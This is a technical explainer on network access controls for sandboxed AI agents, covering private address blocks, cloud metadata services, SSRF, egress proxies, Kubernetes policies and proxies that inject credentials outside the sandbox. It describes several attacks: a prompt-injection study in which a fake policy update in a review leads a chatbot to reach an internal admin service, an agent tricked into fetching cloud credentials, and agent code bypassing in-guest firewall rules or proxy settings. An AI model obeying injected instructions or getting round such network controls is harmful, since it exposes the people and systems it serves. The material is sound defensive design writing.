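# Network access controls for sandboxed AI agents: private address restrictions and proxied access to internal services

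## Private network addresses and what an agent in a sandbox can reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, and ordinary software carries them out. Agents that write and run code usually do so in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a bad command can't damage anything outside it. The harness, the program that calls the model and passes on its commands, may run inside or outside the sandbox. Network access controls decide which other machines a sandbox can exchange traffic with. They usually block private network addresses, which organisations give to their internal machines. This causes problems because much useful work, such as reading a support ticket or querying a database, requires access to those machines.

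Even inside a strong virtual machine, code with an open network connection can send whatever it can read to an outside server, scan the internal network, or use any credentials it finds, as Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells sandboxes with a firewall, but the point applies to any sandbox. Cutting off the network entirely would prevent this but would also remove most of the agent's usefulness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise says that agents need the network to install dependencies and use services, but that unrestricted access lets them harm outside systems, sometimes by sheer volume of requests, and gives them ways to earn reward in training without doing the task.

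### Addresses, names, proxies and encryption

An IP address is a number that a network uses to deliver data to a machine. In version 4 of the protocol (IPv4), an address has 32 bits and is written as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 10.0.12.7. An IPv6 address has 128 bits and is written as hexadecimal digits separated by colons, with a double colon standing for a run of zeros. A port is an additional number that identifies one program on the machine.

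Slash notation describes a block of consecutive addresses. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share, and the remaining bits can take any value. A smaller number therefore means a bigger block. For example, 10.0.0.0/8 fixes 8 bits and leaves 24 free, which gives 16,777,216 addresses, while a /32 is a single IPv4 address.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses. A program looks up a name and then connects to the address, so checking the name is different from checking the address. Whoever controls a name can also change its address between the check and the connection, a trick called DNS rebinding.

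A proxy is a program that takes a request from one machine and makes it again on that machine's behalf, so the request arrives from the proxy's address. An egress proxy handles traffic leaving a sandbox. A reverse proxy sits in front of an organisation's servers and handles requests coming in to them.

TLS, the encryption behind "https", lets a client use a certificate to check that it has reached the right server, and hides the content of the exchange from machines in between. Those machines can still read the destination address and usually the hostname, which the client sends unencrypted at the start, but they cannot read the request's path or its headers, the labelled lines at the top where a client normally puts its password or token. A proxy that has to read or change the headers must decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again (TLS interception), which works only if the sandbox is set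 up to accept the proxy's certificates.

### The ranges that matter

Private addresses began as a way to conserve unique internet addresses. By the mid-1990s, engineers worried that these would run out and, more urgently, that routers could not keep track of them all. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996), better known as RFC 1918, set out three blocks of addresses that any organisation may use internally without asking anyone. Its examples of machines that could use them included airport departure displays and cash registers.

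Many organisations therefore use the same addresses. The address 10.0.12.7 can belong to a different machine in each company, and routers between organisations should not forward traffic for it. A machine with a private address can still use outside services through a gateway. As a side effect, private addresses offer some protection, because a stranger on the internet cannot send a packet directly to 10.0.12.7. Many people now treat them as a security measure, but Rekhter and colleagues did not claim that they were one, and wrote only one line about security, to state that the memo does not cover it.

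Several other blocks have a similarly local meaning. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the official registers, lists them in its *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009) and *IPv6 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2006) and marks every block below as not globally reachable.

| Use | IPv4 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Private networks | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | fc00::/7 |
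| Loopback, a machine's connection to itself | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1/128 |
| Link-local, for one network segment only | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 |
| Carrier-grade NAT, space that providers use behind shared public addresses | 100.64.0.0/10 | no counterpart |
| IPv4 addresses in IPv6 form | – | ::ffff:0:0/96 |

The pairing of fc00::/7 with the three RFC 1918 blocks comes from *IPv6 address types*, a guide by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. IANA added the carrier-grade block to its register in 2012, sixteen years after the private ones, so a block list copied from RFC 1918 does not block it. The last row matters because ::ffff:10.0.12.7 is another way to write 10.0.12.7.

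Even the whole table misses some addresses. In a support thread for Archestra, a platform that runs tools for AI agents, the user matthew.gregor found 168.63.129.16 among the ranges the platform blocks. This is a service address of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but it lies in public address space, so no rule about private ranges would catch it.

An address belongs to a block if its leading bits match the block's fixed bits. This is harder to see for 172.16.0.0/12 because its fixed bits end partway through the second number. The 12 fixed bits cover the first number, 172, and the first four bits of the second, which must be 0001 because 16 is 0001 0000 in binary. The other 20 bits are free, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 addresses, from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255. The address 172.20.4.9 is inside the block because 20 is 0001 0100 in binary, which also begins with 0001. The address 172.32.0.1 is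 an ordinary public address outside the block, because 32 is 0010 0000. A rule that blocks everything beginning with 172 would cut off legitimate public sites, and one that blocks only 172.16.x.x would leave fifteen sixteenths of the private block open.

### Network position as a credential

Many internal services, such as dashboards and admin pages, require no login, on the assumption that only colleagues can connect. Being on the network is a poor substitute for a password because every program on the network has the same access. Revoking that access for one program means moving it off the network.

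*Sandman* (2026), a paper on a sandbox service for training agents, reports that earlier deployments restricted the traffic leaving some sandboxes but not the traffic entering them. In a live check, an unrelated container group on the same cluster ran commands inside these sandboxes. If it had reached a sandbox that grades the agent's work, it could have changed the files there and altered the reward. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox on every call except health checks, and it limits which machines can connect.

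Cloud metadata services rely on network position to control access more heavily than anything else in common use. A virtual machine in the cloud needs a source for its settings and first credentials, and cloud providers wanted to end the bad practice of storing keys on the machine by hand. Amazon Web Services (AWS) therefore put a service at the link-local address 169.254.169.254, where only software on the machine itself can reach it. According to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, the service provides data about the machine and its network, and temporary keys for any role (a named set of permissions) that the customer has attached to the machine. The first version required no further authentication, so any program that could send the service a plain request could get the keys.

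Some builders now test whether their sandboxes can reach metadata services. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, every sandbox tries at start-up to connect to three metadata addresses, two in IPv4 (169.254.169.254 and 169.254.170.2) and one in IPv6 (fd00:ec2::254). The run aborts if any of them replies. None of the three is in an RFC 1918 block. The IPv6 address is in fc00::/7, which rules written only for IPv4 would not cover.

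### Server-side request forgery and the Capital One breach

Attackers exploited servers' network positions long before AI agents existed. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker who cannot reach an internal service directly tricks a server that can into sending it a request the attacker chose. Any feature that fetches a web address on a user's behalf may be vulnerable.

The best-known case is the 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One. According to Krebs on Security (2019), the intruder exploited a misconfiguration in the bank's web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests to its website. The intruder made the firewall relay requests to the AWS metadata service, which returned the firewall's own credentials. These credentials were useful because the bank had given the firewall far more permission than it needed, including the right to list and read the files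 in any of its storage buckets. The trade outlet SC Media reported that the federal complaint described a list of more than 700 folders or buckets. The data included names, incomes and, in a small subset of cases, Social Security numbers. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* puts the number of people affected at more than 100 million. A court convicted the intruder, former AWS engineer Paige Thompson. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Thompson* (2025) vacated her sentence, and the trial judge then imposed the same one again.

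AWS announced a new version of its metadata service, IMDSv2, on 19 November 2019 in *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service*. AWS's explanation of IMDSv2 does not mention Capital One, but PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* immediately connected the two, since the faults IMDSv2 guards against include a misconfigured firewall like the bank's.

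IMDSv2 makes requests harder to relay. A program must first send a PUT request, a type normally used to upload data, to get a secret token that it must attach to every later request. Misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on PUT requests, and an attacker who controls only the address in someone else's request cannot change its type or add a token. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request has an X-Forwarded-For header, which reverse proxies normally add. The packet that carries the token has a "time to live" of 1, so the first machine that tries to forward it discards it. AWS claims, based on its own analysis, that this design stops the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws, but it gives no figures.

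Adoption was slow because AWS left the old version on by default. Four years later, InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of virtual machine would support only IMDSv2, though customers could still enable the old version during the transition. The attack is still in use. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August 2026 that attackers were stealing credentials through a critical SSRF flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects.

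### What an agent adds

A conventional server runs code its programmers wrote, and SSRF needs a bug in that code. An agent runs code that the model has just written and nobody has reviewed. It also reads text from strangers and may follow it as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Tuttle lists an issue, a log entry, a dependency and a source file as places where such text can hide, and all of these are ordinary parts of a software project.

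Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-ticket website to study how injection leads to SSRF. The site's chatbot has a single tool, which fetches any web address, and an administrative interface runs on the same machine at 127.0.0.1, where no remote user can connect. In four of the five scenarios, the attacker types directly to the chatbot, asking it to probe a port, read out user records or delete a user. In one deletion case the response is empty, so the attacker must confirm the deletion some other way. In the fifth scenario, the attacker posts a concert review containing a fake policy update that adds the internal address to the list of permitted ones. The chatbot reads the review when a customer later asks about that concert.

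The seven models tested varied substantially in how susceptible they were to these attacks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian deliberately left out every check on the address, so their experiment cannot show how common the weakness is. It does show where the weakness is. In the hardened version of the site, the list of permitted addresses appeared only in the model's instructions, and whether that restriction worked depended on the model.

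AWS's own platform for running agents had the same two faults as the Capital One case seven years earlier, a reachable metadata service and a role with too many rights. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* relays findings by the security firm Zenity Labs that the platform still used the first version of the metadata service, and that a single prompt could make an agent fetch its temporary credentials. Under the default role, those credentials gave access to other agents' source code and stored conversations in the same account and region. Zenity told AWS in December 2025. AWS had moved the platform to IMDSv2 by February 2026, but the excessive permissions lasted until at least September.

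IMDSv2 is also a weaker defence against an agent with a command line than against a chatbot that can only fetch URLs. Its first two checks are designed to stop an attacker who acts through someone else's request and can control only part of it, but code in a sandbox can control the whole request. AWS's instructions for obtaining and using a token consist of two short shell commands, which an agent can run as easily as an administrator can. The limit on forwarding may still help if the host machine has to forward the sandbox's packets, which depends on how the operator has configured the sandbox's network. Blocking all connections to the metadata address is safer.

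### A ticket at 10.0.12.7

Suppose a company keeps its support tickets on an internal service at 10.0.12.7. The service requires a token with every request. A developer at the company asks a hosted agent, whose sandbox runs on the vendor's machines, to read a ticket and fix the bug it describes.

The request fails before the token is checked, because the vendor blocks private addresses and 10.0.12.7 falls in 10.0.0.0/8. If the vendor lifted the block on that range to make one address reachable, the sandbox could try any of nearly 17 million. It still might not reach the right machine, because 10.0.12.7 identifies a machine only within a particular network. On the vendor's network, the address could belong to a different machine, perhaps one that answers anyone who connects. Someone therefore has to provide a path into the company's network as well as permission to use it.

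If the token is in the sandbox, every program there, including any that the agent has just downloaded, can read it and copy it elsewhere. The ticket is also untrusted text, because a customer may have written it and can easily include instructions to the agent.

Such needs are ordinary. The Archestra user asked about the blocked ranges because some of his tools had to reach services he hosts on 10.1.2.0/24, while others needed the public internet.

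Engineers have three main ways to get the agent its ticket, and they often combine them. With address and routing rules, the operator blocks the private ranges except for a single path to 10.0.12.7, usually on one port. With a credential-injecting proxy, the sandbox sends its request without the token, and a program outside the sandbox checks the destination, adds the token and forwards the request. With a relay, a program inside the company's network opens an outbound connection to the vendor and receives requests for the ticket service over it, so the sandbox needs no route to 10.0.12.7.

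## Blocking private addresses, and opening single routes through the block

The simplest way to control what a sandbox can reach is to drop every packet it sends to a private address. The rule compares the leading bits of the destination address with a list, so nobody has to judge whether the agent is doing what its user asked, obeying an instruction hidden in a ticket, or making a mistake. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues for controls of this kind in its design for running agents on clusters of machines. It assumes that an attacker who gets one instruction past the model chooses everything the agent does afterwards. System prompts and input filters make that less likely but can't rule it out, so every control has to work even when the agent is hostile.

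A full block also protects dashboards and admin pages that have no login, because a program in the sandbox can't send them packets. It also keeps customers apart. A vendor that hosts agents runs many customers' sandboxes on the same hardware, and the other sandboxes, the host machines and the vendor's own control services mostly have private addresses. When matthew.gregor asked Archestra about its block, he described the RFC 1918 ranges as the cluster's own pods, services and nodes.

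Blocking private addresses doesn't stop data from leaving for the public internet. The hosting company NodeOps offers the reverse arrangement in its *Egress-locked Managed Agent worker*, whose sandbox can reach a company's private services but not the public internet. Operators can close the private side to guard against intrusion or the public side to guard against leaks. This choice is harder when an agent needs access to both, such as the ticket-fixing agent, which has to read an internal ticket and probably download public packages.

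### Where a rule can sit

Suppose a program in the sandbox tries to connect to the ticket service at 10.0.12.7. The operating system inside the sandbox (the guest) picks a route and hands the packet to a virtual network card. The host machine receives the packet from that card and either forwards it or drops it. A forwarded packet enters the data centre's network, where a gateway sends it towards its destination. An operator can put the rule that blocks private addresses in the guest, on the host or at the gateway.

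The easiest place to block private addresses is inside the guest. The Czech internet company Seznam publishes a container for agents that sets its rules at start-up with iptables, a standard Linux tool for filtering packets. Such rules stop accidents, but whether they stop an attacker depends on the privileges of the agent's code. Agents often run as root, the administrator account, so that they can install software, and root in a virtual machine can delete the guest's rules with one command. Root in a container can do the same if the operator lets it administer the network.

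A proxy setting in the guest is weaker still, because it only gives programs an address to look up before they connect, and any program can ignore it. LangWatch's *Langy Networking and Egress* calls this kind of proxy "cooperative", as opposed to "mandatory". A proxy becomes mandatory only when something outside the guest blocks the direct route.

Vercel puts its firewall on the host, outside the virtual machine. As Tuttle describes it, the host redirects every outgoing DNS query and TCP connection into the firewall, so a program can't avoid the firewall by ignoring a proxy setting. The firewall records each connection's original destination and checks it against the policy. Tuttle claims that the agent's code can't reach the policy even with root access in its virtual machine.

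Docker, which makes container software, also enforces its rules on the host. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a TCP connection can leave the sandbox only if a rule matches its destination, and an internal resolver applies the same policy to name lookups. By default, Docker turns off UDP, which carries some video and DNS traffic, and it always blocks ICMP, which the ping command uses. Docker has to handle each protocol separately because code can send data out through any protocol the rules don't cover.

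A rule at the gateway is the furthest from the agent's code. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for agents that work with GitHub, puts the agents in private subnets. Their traffic can leave only on port 443, through either private connections to AWS's own services or a single gateway to the internet. But two sandboxes on one host can exchange packets that never pass the gateway. The host also commonly replaces the sandbox's source address with its own, so the gateway can't identify which sandbox sent a packet. A port limit alone doesn't restrict the destination, since nearly every web server on the internet listens on 443.

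### The Beam network design

The sandboxes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* control network access on both the host side and at the gateway. Reflection, the company that trained the Beam model, ran them on more than 20 clusters across two clouds. Each sandbox has its own network component, which runs outside the agent's workload. It processes the agent's packets with a network stack, the software that turns packets into connections, taken from gVisor, a tool for isolating containers. If the policy permits a connection, the component opens a new one to carry the data onward, so the agent's own packets never reach the outside network. Otherwise it drops or refuses the connection.

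The policy can depend on the destination, the protocol, the preceding name lookup and, where needed, the server's identity in the TLS exchange. A permitted connection then goes to an egress service shared by all the sandboxes in a cluster. It travels inside an HTTP CONNECT tunnel, a standard way to ask a proxy to pass data to a destination, and Reflection attaches the sandbox's identity to it. Unlike a plain gateway, the shared service can therefore log every request under the sandbox that made it.

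Reflection kept network policy separate from the isolation of the sandbox itself. It first isolated every sandbox with gVisor, but a growing number of tasks ran into subtle differences from ordinary Linux. It moved those tasks to Kata Containers, which give each sandbox a small virtual machine. The move didn't require a second set of network controls because the network component works the same way with both.

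Parts of the design reduce the number of routes a sandbox needs. The policy can send package downloads to internal mirrors or to chosen snapshots. When a task needs extra container images, the host supplies them as read-only volumes, so the sandbox doesn't need network access or a registry password to fetch them.

One drawback of the design is that some traffic still reaches outside services. To inspect encrypted traffic, Reflection had to install its own certificate authority in several places in each sandbox, and programs that accept only one particular certificate still fail. Reflection reports no attempt to break the design, so the argument for it depends on where the component sits.

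### What the default lists leave out

A rule in the right place must also block the right addresses. Docker's *Network policies*, which covers a version from early 2026, lists eight address ranges that new sandboxes could not reach. The list that matthew.gregor found in Archestra has entries that Docker's lacks, and Seznam's list is shorter than both.

| Range | Docker, early 2026 | Archestra, from matthew.gregor | Seznam |
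|---|---|---|---|
| The three RFC 1918 blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 169.254.0.0/16, link-local | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 127.0.0.0/8, loopback | Yes | Yes | – |
| 100.64.0.0/10, carrier-grade NAT | – | Yes | Yes |
| 168.63.129.16, Azure platform | – | Yes | – |
| 0.0.0.0 | – | Yes | – |
| ::1, fc00::/7 and fe80::/10 (IPv6) | Yes | – | – |

How much a gap matters depends on which machine makes the connection. Seznam's rules apply inside the container, where 127.0.0.1 is the container itself, so blocking loopback would gain little. In Docker's design, a proxy on the developer's computer makes the connection, so 127.0.0.1 is that computer, including any databases and test servers running on it. Docker's proxy checks the address after the name lookup, so it also catches other names for the local machine, such as ip6-localhost. Archestra's list includes 0.0.0.0, an address that some HTTP libraries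 treat as the local machine and that Docker's eight ranges do not cover.

The carrier-grade block, 100.64.0.0/10, holds 4,194,304 addresses. Seznam blocks it because Tailscale, a popular private networking product, gives machines addresses there. A developer's laptop may therefore have working routes to colleagues' machines in that block, and a proxy on the laptop can use them. Under Docker's old default, a web request from the sandbox to one of those machines would have matched no blocking rule.

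Azure's 168.63.129.16 is a public address, so blocking private ranges doesn't cover it and someone has to add it by hand. Docker's list omits it. That matters little on a laptop, since the address works only for machines in Azure, but it is a significant gap for anyone who copies the list onto an Azure server.

A block list has to name every dangerous address, including those that a cloud provider adds later, whereas an allowlist names only what the agent needs. Docker has since moved toward allowlists and deprecated the commands that used the eight-range list. Docker's *Local policy* now offers three presets, two of which, Balanced and Locked Down, refuse everything without a matching rule. Docker's cloud sandboxes also refuse everything by default, though accounts created before this became the default still permit everything. The University of Cambridge runs Docker's sandboxes with a default-deny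 profile that its developers widen for each project.

An allowlist can be too broad in other ways. The Balanced preset permits code hosts and general cloud services, and one version added all of Azure's blob storage, where any Azure customer can open an account and receive files. Docker warns that an agent could use a broad domain such as github.com to leak data.

Mode names are also unreliable. Docker's old documentation used "allowlist mode" for the policy that permits everything except a few blocked destinations, the opposite of the usual meaning. Archestra's "unrestricted" mode blocked all private ranges. Docker's current Open preset permits all outgoing TCP traffic, so someone who chooses it because it sounds like the old default loses the block on private addresses.

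### Making an exception

The first version of Archestra's block had no convenient way to make an exception, so one user worked around it. He ran his tools as servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI systems call external tools. The default mode blocked private addresses and had no override. A stricter mode accepted a list of permitted ranges, but keeping his internal tools separate from those that used the internet would have required a second environment, which he estimated would need 6 GB of memory and 50 GB of disk. Instead, he gave the default environment a long list of ranges covering the whole internet and his internal addresses, which let all his servers reach both.

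Within days, Archestra's team added a setting that permits extra address ranges in addition to the public internet, and the user reported that it worked well. The setting is much easier to maintain than his long list, but it allows nearly as much access. His range, 10.1.2.0/24, contains 256 addresses, and every MCP server in the environment can still reach both that range and the public internet. Archestra's *Environments* now describes separate policies for individual agents, which cover an agent's code sandbox but not its MCP servers.

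Exceptions can be much smaller than that. Docker gives an example rule for 10.1.2.3:22, which opens one port on one machine. The equivalent for the ticket service would be 10.0.12.7:443.

Operators also have to know which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose one rule denies 10.0.0.0/8 and another allows the ticket service at 10.0.12.7. In Docker's early-2026 version, an explicitly allowed host skipped the range check, so the connection went through. In the current version, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, so the connection is blocked. To permit it, the operator has to remove the deny rule and let the default refusal cover the rest of the range. The old behaviour was risky because whoever controlled the DNS records of an allowed name could point it at an internal machine.

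An exception can also be limited in time. Tuttle recommends changing the policy as the work proceeds, for example by allowing access to a package registry during set-up and blocking it before any generated code runs. An operator could similarly open the route to the ticket service while the agent reads the ticket, then close it before the agent builds the project and runs whatever it has downloaded. If the agent has to update the ticket afterwards, the operator would need to reopen the route.

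### Moving the sandbox inside the company

None of these exceptions helps when the sandbox runs on a vendor's network, because 10.0.12.7 does not reach the company's ticket service from there. One solution is to run the sandbox inside the company's own network.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers self-hosted sandboxes for its hosted agents in a public beta. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the customer runs a program called a worker, which connects outward over HTTPS and collects jobs from a queue at Anthropic. The model stays on Anthropic's machines and requests actions, such as a shell command, and the worker carries them out locally and sends back the results. The customer's network doesn't have to accept incoming connections, and commands run inside that network, where 10.0.12.7 is the address of the ticket service.

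The arrangement keeps less data inside the customer's network than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Files and repositories stay within the customer's perimeter, as Anthropic promises in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, but the inputs and outputs of every action still go to Anthropic because the model needs them to decide what to do next. If the agent reads a ticket, its text leaves the network. Podala Narasimha counts this channel among the risks that remain in any design with an outside model, since the network has to permit traffic to the model.

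Self-hosting also increases a company's exposure if the company changes nothing else, because it puts unreviewed code on the same network as the services that the vendor's block used to protect. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for restricting outgoing traffic and warns that without restrictions a compromised action can reach any outside host. Such an action can also reach internal hosts unless the customer's firewall separates the sandbox from them.

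The worker's key to the job queue is another risk because it covers a whole environment. Anthropic suggests separate workspaces and environments for users who don't trust each other, to keep one user's code away from another's sessions.

### Peering, and the objection that it connects too much

A company can instead leave the sandbox with the vendor and connect its own network to the vendor's. Cloud customers usually have a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network within the provider's data centres. Peering links two VPCs, so machines in one can send packets to private addresses in the other. Each side adds entries to its route table, which lists the link to use for each block of addresses. A virtual private network (VPN) can similarly link the networks through an encrypted connection over the internet. Anthropic lists VPC peering among the features of Vercel's sandboxes, and says that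 Cloudflare's sandboxes can connect to internal services over Cloudflare's network.

Kurylenko (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, thinks VPNs and peering are the wrong tool because they create "broad network connectivity" when the agent needs only one narrow integration. OpenAI has an interest in this comparison, because the article presents OpenAI's own tunnel, which carries requests to chosen internal services without joining the networks. The objection still fairly describes how people often set up such links. Routing a whole block is easiest, and Vercel uses 10.0.0.0/8 as its example of an address range to allow.

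But the company can keep the link narrow by adding a route for 10.0.12.7/32 alone and having its firewall accept only port 443 from the vendor's sandboxes. Packets for any other internal address then have no route. Tuttle asks for this setup, with one private service reachable and the rest of the private address space blocked. It is best for the company to enforce the limit at its own end too, because a rule in the vendor's firewall protects the company only as long as the vendor configures it correctly.

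Narrow rules address Kurylenko's complaint about breadth, but not the complaint that a network link is a lot of machinery for one tool. Staff on both sides have to agree on the routes and update them when the service moves. Overlapping address ranges are also common. If both networks use 10.0.0.0/16, for example, ordinary peering won't work until someone renumbers or translates addresses. A company with one ticket service and one agent may reasonably decide that the link isn't worth the effort. A company with dozens of internal services and a network team may find that it adds little to what the team already does.

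### Default deny in Kubernetes

Many companies run agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address, and administrators group pods into namespaces. Network policies control which pods and addresses a pod can exchange traffic with. Without one, a pod can often send traffic anywhere. On the UK Ministry of Justice's platform, for example, each namespace allows traffic to the public internet by default, and the ministry's *Blocking egress traffic from my namespace* provides a rule for teams that want to block it.

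Podala Narasimha instead starts by denying all traffic in both directions. The sample policy for an agent's pod then permits only the cluster's DNS service, a gateway that passes on the agent's tool calls, and the hostname of one model provider on port 443. The sandboxes that run generated code typically get no external access. The policy lets an agent's pod look up any name, which leaves a small gap because code can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up.

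Standard Kubernetes network policies can't match hostnames. Tools that add this feature usually watch DNS replies and permit the addresses in them. Podala Narasimha compares the three big managed services. Amazon's built-in policies can't match hostnames, so users have to install a separate product or force traffic through a proxy. Microsoft sells the feature as an add-on and notes that performance may drop above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Google includes it but caps each hostname at 50 addresses. An internal service with a fixed address doesn't need a hostname rule, because an ordinary policy can permit the address directly (e.g. 10.0.12.7/32).

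A policy may also have no effect, because Kubernetes stores network policies but leaves enforcement to the cluster's networking software, some of which ignores them. Archestra warns users that creating a policy object does not by itself isolate anything. The only way to find out whether a policy is enforced is to try a forbidden connection from inside a pod.

Podala Narasimha's paper rates seven layers of defence against ten kinds of threat. It rates network rules as a primary defence against only one, data theft, and as a supporting defence against four others, such as malicious code and hijacked goals. The gateway for tool calls has a larger role because it can check the arguments of a request. These ratings are one author's judgement, and the paper reports no measurements.

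### Giving each agent its own identity

Unlike rules about destinations, rules about sources have to identify the caller, and an IP address doesn't do that reliably. The ticket service's firewall may accept packets from the sandboxes' addresses, but many agents can share an address, and Kubernetes reuses a pod's address after the pod is gone. An overlay network, which is a virtual network that runs on top of the ordinary one, uses a cryptographic identity instead of the source address and admits a connection only after the caller has proved that identity.

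*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that uses certificates to control which services an agent can reach. When a message arrives for an agent, the platform starts a pod and issues a certificate for that instance alone. Every connection begins with a TLS exchange in which both sides present certificates, so the platform knows which agent is calling before any application code runs, and a stolen address alone gives an attacker no access. Policies list the services each agent may use, and the overlay refuses everything else. By default, the platform stops the pod and deletes its identity after the agent has been idle for five minutes, which limits how long a stolen certificate is useful.

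The company could then let the developer's agent reach the ticket service and refuse a colleague's agent on the same host. But all the programs in a pod share one identity. A small helper program in each pod automatically forwards the other programs' traffic onto the overlay, so a malicious package that the agent has installed may get the same access as the agent.

Agyn's support for narrow access is also unfinished. Benkovich and Valkov list "per-exposure Dial-policy scoping" among the remaining work. In OpenZiti, the overlay software Agyn uses, Dial policies control which identities may connect to which services. Their evaluation only compares Agyn's features with those of four other platforms in a table, and includes no attacks.

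### The ticket service under each approach

With a full block, the agent cannot fetch the ticket, but the developer can paste its text into the conversation. This takes a few seconds and is adequate for one bug. The text may still contain a malicious instruction, but the agent cannot reach any internal service to carry it out. Pasting by hand is impractical when the company wants an agent to work through a hundred tickets overnight.

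With narrow access, the company might run the sandbox in a separate part of its network and deny all traffic by default. It would permit only 10.0.12.7 on port 443, the connection to the model vendor, and an internal package mirror like those in Beam's design. All these rules would sit outside the sandbox. The agent could still read every ticket in the queue, but a script hidden in a package could not scan the network or send the company's data to an attacker's server.

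The rules cannot control what an agent does over an open route. A request to read one ticket and a request to delete all of them go to the same address and port. If the company runs several internal sites behind one reverse proxy at 10.0.12.7, the route opens all of them. Many ticket systems can also fetch a web address themselves, to preview a link or import an attachment. An agent that can ask the ticket service to fetch an internal page regains some of the access that the block removed. This is server-side request forgery, the same technique that worked against Capital One.

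The route also doesn't authorize the agent to use the ticket service, which still requires a token with every request. If the company puts the token in the sandbox, the address rules limit where a thief can send it, but any program in the sandbox can use it to make requests to the service.

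## Proxies that add the credential outside the sandbox

The ticket service checks whether a request has a valid token, but it cannot detect which program added it. A proxy outside the sandbox can therefore add the token after the request leaves, so the agent's code can use the service without holding the token. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, argues that a human developer may need to see a key to debug a new integration, but an agent usually needs only the access the key gives. Loganathan writes for LangChain, which sells such a proxy as part of its LangSmith platform.

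Anthropic also concluded that credentials should stay outside the sandbox, after first running its hosted agents with them inside. *Scaling Managed Agents*, its engineering post from April 2026, describes an early design in which the harness, the session log and the sandbox shared one container. The code that Claude wrote ran alongside the access tokens, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment variables. An attacker with the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

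Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach because it didn't want to rely on narrow scopes alone, which limit each token to a few operations. Its reasoning was that anyone who picks a scope has to guess what a model can't do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less safe as models improve. For example, a token that can only read tickets seems harmless, but it can expose a password if a customer pastes one into a ticket. This is a good reason to move tokens, but narrowing their scopes is still useful because a hidden token has the same rights as a visible one, and an agent can still misuse it through the proxy.

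Readable tokens get stolen. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) recounts a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware ran the AI command-line tools it found on those machines to search for secrets. Tokens also leak by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) studied skills, third-party packages that extend an agent, and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities to debug logging. Agent frameworks feed a program's printed output back to the model, so a line that prints a token for debugging also puts it in the model's context.

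### One request to the ticket service

Suppose the company's DNS gives 10.0.12.7 the name tickets.corp.example, and the company runs both the sandbox and the proxy on its own network. The operator stores the real token with the proxy, along with a rule that names the host and the header. The sandbox gets a placeholder, a string that the ticket service would reject, in the environment variable where the ticket client expects its token. Some proxies work without one, but many clients refuse to start if the variable is empty. A request then goes through these steps:

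1. The agent runs a command to fetch ticket 4127. The client copies the placeholder into the Authorization header, just as it would copy a real token.
2. The request reaches the proxy, which works out which sandbox sent it.
3. The proxy looks for a rule that lets this sandbox use a credential at tickets.corp.example.
4. The proxy replaces the header's value with the real token.
5. The proxy opens its own connection to 10.0.12.7 and forwards the request.
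6. The service checks the token and returns the ticket, which the proxy passes back to the sandbox.

The request leaves the sandbox like this:

```
GET /tickets/4127 HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.corp.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-5c1e
```

The ticket service receives this:

```
GET /tickets/4127 HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.corp.example
Authorization: Bearer <the real token>
```

*Credential proxy*, a tutorial from the machine-learning pipeline software company ZenML, demonstrates this approach. An agent uses the command-line tool curl to fetch a page from a mock wiki that requires a token. The proxy's log shows it adding an Authorization header, and the wiki's log shows the request arriving with a token and succeeding. The token is in the proxy's environment variables, but a search for it in the sandbox's environment variables finds nothing. The demonstration uses unencrypted HTTP, so adding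 the header is much easier than it would be with most real services.

Proxies identify the sandbox in different ways. ZenML gives each run its own password for the proxy. Any program in the sandbox can read that password, but the password only gives access to the proxy. Freestyle, another sandbox vendor, identifies each virtual machine by its private source address. OpenShell, an open-source sandbox started by NVIDIA, also identifies which program in the sandbox is making the request. According to Red Hat, which contributes to the project, OpenShell checks a cryptographic hash of the program's file, so a rule can let the agent's own runtime reach GitHub while refusing curl. The check helps less if the permitted program is an interpreter such as Python, because its hash is the same whatever script it runs.

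The rules also differ in which parts of a request they check. ZenML's demonstration checks only the host, so every request to the wiki gets the token, whatever its path or method. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* can also check the path and other headers, and it uses the first rule that matches. An operator could therefore use one token for reading tickets and another for a reporting interface on the same host.

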